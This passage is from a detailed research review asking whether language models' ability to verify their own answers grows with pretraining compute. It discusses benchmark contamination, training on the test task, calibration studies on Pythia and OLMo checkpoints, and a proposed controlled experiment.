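Song and colleagues chose base models to keep post-training out of their comparison, but developers now put some post-training material into pretraining. Chan and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which pretraining ends with mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller, higher-quality set of texts, typically mathematics or code.

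*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how developers' choices can make pretraining data more like benchmark tests. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive tests on benchmarks, which can favour test-like text even if nobody adds any on purpose.

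Restricting a study to base models therefore excludes RLHF and other reward training, but only part of instruction tuning.

If every model in a family is trained on the same data mixture, the family's intercept absorbs the average benefit of its instruction data. The slope could still be affected, because a larger model may learn more from the same instruction data. For instance, it may learn to follow a verification prompt, which small base models often fail to do. Compute would still cause the improvement, in the sense that a developer who scaled up this recipe would get it. But the slope would be specific to recipes that include instruction data, and a developer who left it out might see a flatter one.

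### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have a way to correct for training on the test task, which is to do more of it. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention these practices. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

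A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and c is the log compute at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute.

Newer models led older ones by 19 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K and about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU. Afterwards the difference was about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already seen plenty of similar material.

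Fine-tuning also created the lead artificially. When only the older models were fine-tuned, they scored 22 points higher on GSM8K than their original versions at equal compute. Fine-tuning both groups afterward removed the difference.

Differences between model families also shrank after the shared fine-tuning. Before it, Qwen-1.5 looked better than Llama-2, and the Pythia models, whose training data probably contains little test-like material, did no better than guessing at any size. Afterwards, all three families followed similar trends. Tests of only the original Pythia models could have led to the conclusion that more compute does not improve mathematical performance.

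The interpretation of the GSM8K result is debatable. Worked solutions teach arithmetic reasoning as well as the format, so the fine-tuning may have given older models a real skill that newer ones already had. In that case, the newer models' lead came from relevant data as much as from test preparation.

The evidence from multiple-choice benchmarks is clearer. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when researchers scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. When they presented the same questions as lettered options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points, and that lead didn't come from compute. Memorized questions should have helped in both formats, so the lead seems to come from practice with lettered options.

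All of this work concerned solving problems, and nobody seems to have applied the correction to self-verification. Doing so would mean giving each base model the same training in judging answers before measuring its gap. In the closest experiment, by Chen and colleagues, training models to judge answers cut the 7B model's lead over the 1.5B model by more than half. This suggests the correction could matter a great deal, but the experiment used only three instruction-tuned models from one family.

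Test preparation can change the relative gap even if it doesn't improve a model's ability to judge answers. Suppose a verifier is 20% more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, which is in the range estimated earlier for Qwen-1.5. If its solver's accuracy rises 19 points, from 40% to 59%, the relative gap rises from 7.4% to 10.6%. In the fit to 16 models, a rise of that size takes about 3.4 times as much compute. Fitting a separate intercept for each model family removes most of this effect, but it remains in charts that pool families from different years.

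The correction might also change the shape of the trend within a family. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, and log compute explained 95% of the variation in scores instead of 63%. If verification behaves similarly, the smallest models in *Mind the Gap*, which gained nothing from filtering, might start to benefit from it. The slope over the sizes that Song and colleagues tested could then be shallower and steadier.

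### Contamination in GSM8K and MATH

GSM8K has been public since 2021, and copies of its questions are all over the web. To measure how much this inflates scores, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people in the same style. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what share price would give him a total profit of $24 (the answer is $44).

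The new problems in GSM1k seem comparable to those in GSM8K. People trying to identify the one GSM1k problem in a set of five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group, given 15 minutes, solved slightly more problems from GSM1k than from GSM8K. Lower scores on GSM1k are therefore unlikely to be due to harder problems.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Scores fell for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size and for some Llama models, while the leading commercial models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorization. The affected models could still reason. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

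An 8-point inflation in solver accuracy is small compared with the differences within a model family, such as the rise from 11% to 75% in Qwen-1.5. For the verifier in the previous example, raising solver accuracy from 67% to 75% adds only about 1.2 points to the relative gap. Contamination therefore can't have produced much of the published trend by inflating solver accuracy. It could have a larger effect if it changes the verifier's verdicts. Comparing the gap on GSM8K and GSM1k would be a good way to test this, since a gap that exists only on GSM8K would point to memorization, but Zhang and colleagues measured only solving.

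In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized MATH problems by giving them the beginning of a problem and letting them continue. From the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

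| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, and the last two columns cover competitions and problems released after the Qwen2.5 models. A model that was only good at guessing how mathematics problems continue should have completed some of these newer problems too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

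Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave reliable gains. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards mostly helped the model retrieve what it had memorized. A developer who trains a model on its own filtered answers could be misled in the same way, since a rising score on MATH-500 doesn't show that the filter works.

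The finding applies most directly to Song and colleagues' test of Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH, which showed no scaling trend anyway. Their clearest trend comes from GSM8K and older Qwen models. Wu and colleagues didn't test these, but they cite earlier work that found signs of contamination in early versions of Qwen.

An experiment with deliberate contamination confirms that the effect on scores can be large. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on either 15,000 clean examples or a slightly smaller set that included three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 42.5%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of relevant data raised scores more than the leaked questions did.

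### Recognising an answer without producing it

Contamination can raise or lower a self-verification score, depending on how much the model has retained. The table applies the earlier formula to a single question, with invented acceptance rates.

| What the model has retained | Solver accuracy | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
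| Nothing | 20% | 90% | 60% | 7.3 points | 9.1% |
| Enough to recognise the answer | 20% | 90% | 30% | 22.9 points | 28.6% |
| Enough to produce it most of the time | 90% | 90% | 30% | 6.4 points | 64.3% |
| The whole answer | 100% | 90% | No wrong answers to judge | 0 points | Undefined (0 ÷ 0) |

A model that has fully memorized the answer $616 gives it every time. The filter then has no wrong answers to remove, however good the model's judgment is, so a benchmark full of such questions would make self-verification look useless. A model that has only partly memorized the problem may usually answer $700 but still recognize $616 when it comes up. Its gap in the table then triples, even though it hasn't become any better at checking arithmetic.

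Randomness in sampling could produce this halfway state even when a model has memorized an entire solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text with known numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Models trained on many copies recited the solutions almost perfectly when they always chose the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40, because a single wrong token can stop a model from reciting the rest of a memorized text. Studies of self-verification have to sample varied answers, so a model may fail to recite a solution that it would still recognize. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test recognition.

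Davidson and colleagues trained language models on invented facts. They used two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model trained on 150 facts, with ten differently worded sentences for each. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text contained no questions. The researchers then asked each model what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether a false candidate does.

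Before the gap closed, the models went through a stage where they could judge candidates well but could still almost never name the cure. Phi-4-mini still had a gap at the end of training. The loss fell steadily throughout, so the loss curve did not show when the gap opened or closed.

If a model has read a benchmark question a few times, the answer may be easier for it to recognise than to produce. Further training on other material can bring that gap back. When Davidson and colleagues then trained their models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off well above it. The same could happen in real pretraining, where a model may read a benchmark early and then trillions of tokens of other text.

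Exposure doesn't necessarily teach a model to reject wrong answers, though. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both it and the old one. Such contamination would raise the false positive rate and shrink the gap.

Results on invented facts may not carry over to GSM8K, because recognising the name of a cure takes no reasoning and a word problem offers other ways to check an answer. König and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning over several passes exaggerates memorization compared with pretraining, where a model usually sees most of its text once. The order of learning also varies. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a pretraining run in which the model learned verification long after generation.

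### Whether larger models memorize more

One objection is that contamination alone needn't produce a trend with model size. If Meta trained all three Llama-2 models on the same text, they were exposed to the same benchmark questions equally often. If each model benefited equally, all three scores would rise by the same amount and the trend would not change.

That holds only if large and small models retain equal amounts from the same exposure, and there is good evidence that they don't. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and the larger ones gained more from any given number of copies of the test set. This was true even though the larger models were trained on more text, which made the test set a much smaller share of their training data. A hundred copies were equivalent to about a fifth of the smallest model's training data and only 2% of the largest's. *LeakScale*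 (Singh, 2026) also cites earlier work by Carlini and colleagues that found more memorization in models with greater capacity.

More memorization in larger models could make the absolute gap between verifying and producing answers either shrink or grow with model size. In the invented-facts experiment, larger models moved faster through the stage where a model can recognise an answer but not produce it. The same exposure might therefore leave a small model at that stage and a large one able to produce the answer, which would make the gap shrink with size. But after training on unrelated facts, larger models also kept more of their ability to verify, which would make the gap grow.

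Other findings suggest that the link between model size and contamination is not simple. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, extra training on new text weakened the effect of contamination sooner in larger models. This training raised the loss on MATH for 93M models that had seen one copy of the test set, but for 34M models only if they had seen about 32 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports that the effect of leaked questions grows with repetition but can fade during pretraining.

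*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the largest models it tested tended to have much lower contamination scores, and conjectures that they rely less on memory because they can work out the answers. Zhang and colleagues favour a similar explanation for Mistral Large, the only Mistral model that did as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, since Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data only for its largest model. Memory may therefore account for less of a large model's score even if the model has memorized more. Contamination would then raise small models' solving accuracy the most, and therefore their relative gap, which would flatten the trend.

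In his own experiment, Singh found no consistent effect of model size on how much leaked answers raised accuracy. He fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B on the answers to half of 2,048 new programming tasks and, in a separate run, on the answers to the other half. Each task offered four options, and a model that had not seen the leaked answer could only guess. The leak raised accuracy on database queries by 10.7 points for Gemma and 3.2 for Mistral, but on Python tasks by 4.3 for Gemma and 7.2 for Mistral. The models come from different developers, and Singh used different sampling temperatures and fine-tuning strengths, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

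The gains from contamination persisted when Singh reworded the tasks, but disappeared in Schaeffer and colleagues' models when the problems were rephrased. This is probably because Singh's models only had to link a label to one of four options, while Schaeffer's had to reproduce a whole solution from memory. Judging whether a familiar answer is correct is closer to Singh's task, so rewording GSM8K questions may not remove the effect of contamination on self-verification.

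Contamination can still affect the results when the solver is held fixed. In *Mind the Gap*, larger verifiers were better at grading the same answers, so solver accuracy and the difficulty of the errors can't explain the improvement. But the larger verifiers may have memorized more of the correct answers, which would improve their grading without their having to follow the reasoning.

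## Experiments that hold the training recipe fixed

Comparing models that differ in little besides pretraining compute gives the clearest evidence of its effect. Researchers have two ways of getting such models.

One approach is to train models of several sizes on the same text, with the same tokenizer, by the same developer and usually at about the same time. But compute then varies only with parameter count, as in Llama-2, so the comparison can't show whether the same compute would have helped as much if used to train on more text. It also doesn't control for other things that change with size, such as how much of a leaked benchmark a model memorizes and which mistakes it later has to judge.

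The other way is to save copies of one model, called checkpoints, during training and test each of them. Size and architecture stay fixed while the token count grows. However, the checkpoints aren't independent, because an accident early in the run affects all the later ones. Developers also tend to lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which can improve scores by itself, and some change the training text partway through.

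In König and colleagues' framework, more parameters and more tokens are different treatments, so the two designs could disagree without either being wrong.

### Self-evaluation in one laboratory's models

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic compared models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all trained with the same setup on 850 billion tokens each. By the 6ND estimate, their training compute ranges from 4.1 × 10²¹ to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, a 65-fold increase. The largest model's compute is close to that of Qwen-2 7B.

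Each model answered trivia questions, supplied missing words in passages, did arithmetic, solved GSM8K problems and wrote short Python functions. It then received a question again with one of its own answers and chose between "True" and "False". The probability it gave to "True" was its score for the answer. The method worked best when the prompt also contained 20 examples and five of the model's own attempts at the question.

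Self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases. Answers that the model scored above 50% were right more often than its answers in general, and this difference grew with size. Some of that growth is arithmetic, though, because an absolute gap in accuracy grows at first as a weak model gets better at solving the tasks, even if it gets no better at judging its answers. On several of the tasks the smaller models got almost everything wrong, so the gap could grow a lot this way as size increased.

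The Brier score, another of the paper's measures, can mislead in the opposite direction. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Suppose a small model solves 2% of programming tasks and gives every answer a 2% chance of being right. Its Brier score is about 0.02, although its probabilities are useless for choosing between answers because they are all the same. Now suppose a larger model solves half the tasks. It gives half its answers an 80% chance of being right and the rest a 20% chance, and each group is right at exactly the stated rate. These probabilities are useful for choosing between answers, but the model's Brier score is worse, at 0.16. Kadavath and colleagues use this effect to explain why Brier scores didn't improve with size on programming.

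Their best evidence comes from having models of each size judge answers from models of every other size, with the judgments scored by AUROC. Answers from smaller models were always easier to judge, and larger models were better judges. AUROC also rose with size when each model judged its own answers, even though larger models' answers were harder to judge. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff or directly on the share of right answers, so the arithmetic that inflates the relative gap can't explain this result. Differences between developers can't explain it either.

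A model could still get a high AUROC by recognising which questions are easy, without examining the answers. Kadavath and colleagues tested for a similar problem in a related skill, predicting from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They compared two 12B models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger, lower-quality web collection. If the predictions reflected only the difficulty of a question, they shouldn't depend on which of the two models could answer it.

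Each model was only slightly more confident than the other on trivia questions that it alone answered correctly. On 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's average confidence was 46% and B's was 41%. On 826 that only B answered correctly, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be a sense of which questions are hard, and larger models could be better at judging that.

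Even in this controlled series, the direction of the trend depended on the measure. When the researchers used the variety of a model's sampled programs to predict whether it could solve a programming task, AUROC fell as model size increased. Larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked, so variety no longer indicated that a model couldn't solve the task.

### Calibration across sizes and training steps

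Zhu and colleagues (2023) used both designs to study calibration in Pythia, a suite of open research models. They tested eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They also tested selected checkpoints of the 1.4B model.

On ordinary text, calibration error was below 0.1 at every size, so there was little to improve. Size made more difference when the models had to produce names in Wikipedia passages. On MMLU, every size did only slightly better than guessing, yet calibration error fell steadily as the models grew. Across the 1.4B model's checkpoints, accuracy also barely rose as calibration improved, until the last checkpoint, at step 143,000, where calibration error rose again. Zhu and colleagues suspect overfitting, but there are no later checkpoints to test this.

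They suggest, based on the drop in the larger models' confidence, that these models were more aware of what they couldn't do. But a model can become better calibrated by lowering its confidence, without learning anything about its answers.

 

If two models are both right 26% of the time, but one has an average confidence of 45% and the other 30%, their calibration errors are about 0.19 and 0.04, even if neither is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. None of the three tests involved a model judging an answer.

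These are early models, and later work has replicated the results only in part. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) also found that the largest models were the best calibrated on questions about factual relations. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models from 0.5B to 72B parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, which leaves little room for calibration to improve with size. The closest replication for judging answers is the Llama-2 half of the fixed-answer experiment in *Mind the Gap*, where the larger models were again better verifiers.

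### The best-controlled open models may be too weak

Pythia would be the natural model family for measuring the generation-verification gap itself. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, know of no other public family that densely covers a range of both parameter counts and training token counts. Song and colleagues tested Pythia and OPT, an older family from Meta. They report that both behaved like the other small models in their study, whose gaps they describe as zero or negative with nearly all verification methods.

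They give no figures for Pythia or OPT, and the results in their table for the other small models are less negative than their description suggests. Across eight combinations of format and cutoff, Qwen-1.5 0.5B had six negative gaps, but Qwen-2 0.5B had only one and Llama-2 7B had none. Most of the positive gaps were tiny. Pythia may also have had small positive gaps that a more sensitive measure would detect.

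Any gains would be small, probably because the Pythia models used relatively little training compute. Pythia 12B, the largest model, took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs to train, which is less than Qwen-1.5 1.8B (relative gap of 3%) and about a quarter of Llama-2 7B (0.4%). The whole suite is therefore at or below the bottom of the compute range in which the published trend appears. Finding no increase in the gap across Pythia would be only weak evidence against an effect of compute at larger scales.

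Tests on newer, stronger open models haven't yet settled the question. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a checkpoint's confidence follows its own knowledge as that knowledge changes, using pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7B and 32B) and Marin 8B. They measured confidence by the probability of the model's answer, because base checkpoints did badly when asked to state their confidence in words.

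On Jeopardy questions, Marin 8B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.886. The AUROC fell to 0.760 on questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong, where question difficulty can't help because both checkpoints answer the same question. This agrees with the results for the two 12B models at Anthropic, and it means a rising AUROC across checkpoints could partly reflect better estimates of question difficulty. A version of the model trained to report its confidence on those same checkpoints reached 0.825, so the models contained more usable information than their answer probabilities captured.

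### One model followed through training

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, from June 2026, comes closer to testing verification. The researchers followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints and tested 230 simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, in six formats. They counted a fact as learned in a format once the model's average probability for the correct response, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6. They counted a format as having emerged once the model had learned a quarter of the facts in it.

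*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 for OLMo 3's main pretraining stage, followed by 47,600 steps of midtraining and 11,921 steps of training on long texts. The table shows where each format falls on that timeline.

| Format | When it emerged | Share of the main stage completed |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 steps | 5% |
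| Filling in a blank | 70,000 steps | 5% |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 steps | 6% |
| Choosing the right answer from four | 99,000 steps | 7% |
| Choosing the wrong answer from two | 868,000 steps | 61% |
| Judging a statement true or false | Long-text stage | 100%, plus midtraining |

The model's training compute grew 20-fold between the point where sentence completion emerged and the end of the main stage, but verification still hadn't emerged. It emerged after two further stages that added only about 4% more steps.

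As compute increased in this run, verification stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose suddenly at the end, at the same point that the training text changed. Every checkpoint after the change has both more compute and different data, so the run can't separate their effects, even though size, architecture and developer stayed the same. The sudden rise therefore doesn't establish that verification needs a certain amount of compute.

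Such a jump can be large on other tasks. *How2Everything* (2026) tested checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo-2 7B, on how-to procedures. Over the last tenfold increase in pretraining steps, the score rose from 4.7 to 10.4. Midtraining then raised it to 22.3, a gain about twice as large as the one from ten times the compute. To separate the effect of the new text from that of the extra compute, a developer could copy the model when the text changes, train one copy on the new text and the other on the old text for the same number of steps with the same learning rates, and compare the two.

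A later checkpoint can also be worse than an earlier one without any planned change in training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) finds that OLMo 3 32B generalises consistently better at 4.5 trillion tokens than at 4.9 trillion. The researchers picked these two checkpoints, so the drop may not be typical, but it is a good reason not to infer a trend from single checkpoints.

### Why verification came first in one experiment and last in the other

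When Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. In OLMo 3, verification came last. The most likely explanation is that Davidson and colleagues started with finished models that could already answer true-or-false questions, so only the facts were new, whereas OLMo 3 also had to learn the format.

Two of the OLMo results support this. The format of the question accounted for 60% of the variation in the model's log-probabilities for correct answers at the end of the main stage, but only 12% after the two short stages. Once the model could judge statements true or false, it correctly judged most of the facts it had already learned to produce (76% to 94%, depending on the format in which it had learned them). Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

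The scoring also differed. Davidson and colleagues let their models reason first and counted correct verdicts. The OLMo study measured the probability of the first token and set a threshold of 0.6 after adjusting for guessing. For a two-way choice, that means an average probability of 80% for the correct verdict. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 75% for every true statement and 45% for every false one. These probabilities separate true statements from false ones perfectly, but the average probability for the correct verdict is only 65%, so the model would not count as having learned to verify. The OLMo models may therefore have had this weaker ability to verify long before they reached the threshold.

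The format probably doesn't fully explain why the ability appears late. In finished OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models, the same researchers found small sets of components that a model needed for one fact in one format. Switching them off did much less damage to the same fact in other formats. A model may therefore have to learn some of what it needs for judging a fact separately. To test the role of format directly, researchers could give every OLMo checkpoint the same brief training in answering true-or-false questions, then measure how well each one ranks true statements above false ones. If the ability then appeared in early checkpoints, its late appearance without that training would be mostly due to format.

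Neither experiment had models judge their own worked solutions, so the order could be different again for mathematics.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary parameters and tokens independently. A laboratory could train models with 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters on 333 billion, 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, in all nine combinations. It would repeat the nine runs with two data recipes, one of ordinary web text and one that replaces part of that text with worked and checked mathematics. No model would be trained on a teacher model's outputs, and each run would complete its own learning-rate schedule.

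Every model then gets the same short post-training. This should be supervised training without rewards, since reward training can distort calibration. It should also include practice at judging answers, because Chen and colleagues found that training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably make it a better judge.

Finally, each model judges both its own answers and one common pool of answers from outside solvers, to newly written questions as well as public ones. For each recipe, the analyst fits:

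score = α + b_N log₁₀ N + b_D log₁₀ D

If a score depended only on compute, b_N would equal b_D, because log C = log 6 + log N + log D. The grid also allows a direct check, because training a 1B model on 3 trillion tokens, a 3B model on 1 trillion or a 9B model on a third of a trillion takes the same compute, 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Compute improves judgment, however the developer spends it | Scores on the common pool rise under both recipes, and the three equal-compute models tie |
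| Parameters matter more than tokens | Among the equal-compute models, the 9B model judges the common pool best |
| Training data does most of the work | The two recipes differ widely at equal compute, and scores rise little under the plain one |
| The relative gap mostly reflects solver accuracy | The gap on own answers rises with compute, but AUROC on the common pool stays flat |
| Larger models only handle the format better | A trend appears before the shared post-training and disappears after it |
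| Larger models have memorized more answers | The trend appears on public questions but not on new ones |

Several of these could be true at once, and then the sizes of the effects would matter more than which row fits best. AUROC should compare answers to the same question, so that a model can't raise its score by recognizing which questions are hard.

Training each combination twice, to allow for chance differences between runs, would require 36 models and about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in total. That is slightly more than Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen-1.5 72B, and none of the models would be worth releasing. Even then, the largest would use only about as much compute as Qwen-1.5 7B, and the three equal-compute models would each use less than Qwen-1.5 1.8B, for which the published gap is small.

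The number of models also limits precision. If the 18 models trained under one recipe scattered around their trend by about 2 points of relative gap, as the Qwen-1.5 family does, the slope per tenfold increase in compute would be uncertain by about 2 points. The difference between b_N and b_D would be uncertain by about 4 points, which is two thirds of the effect estimated from published models. Testing each model on more questions would reduce only part of this scatter, because some of it comes from the training runs.

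Using too few questions would add sampling error. Schaeffer and Levi's group used 128 problems per benchmark because sampling many attempts from every checkpoint took a lot of compute. With 128 independent questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with about 3 points for the full GSM8K test. Having every model judge the same answers would make comparisons between models more precise, because much of the error would cancel.

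A first step that needs much less compute would be to give the existing Pythia checkpoints the shared post-training and test them on the common pool. In a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, shared fine-tuning brought Pythia's mathematics scores into line with those of other model families. If it had the same effect on Pythia's judging, researchers could at least use the suite to test whether parameters and tokens contribute equally to judging under one data recipe.
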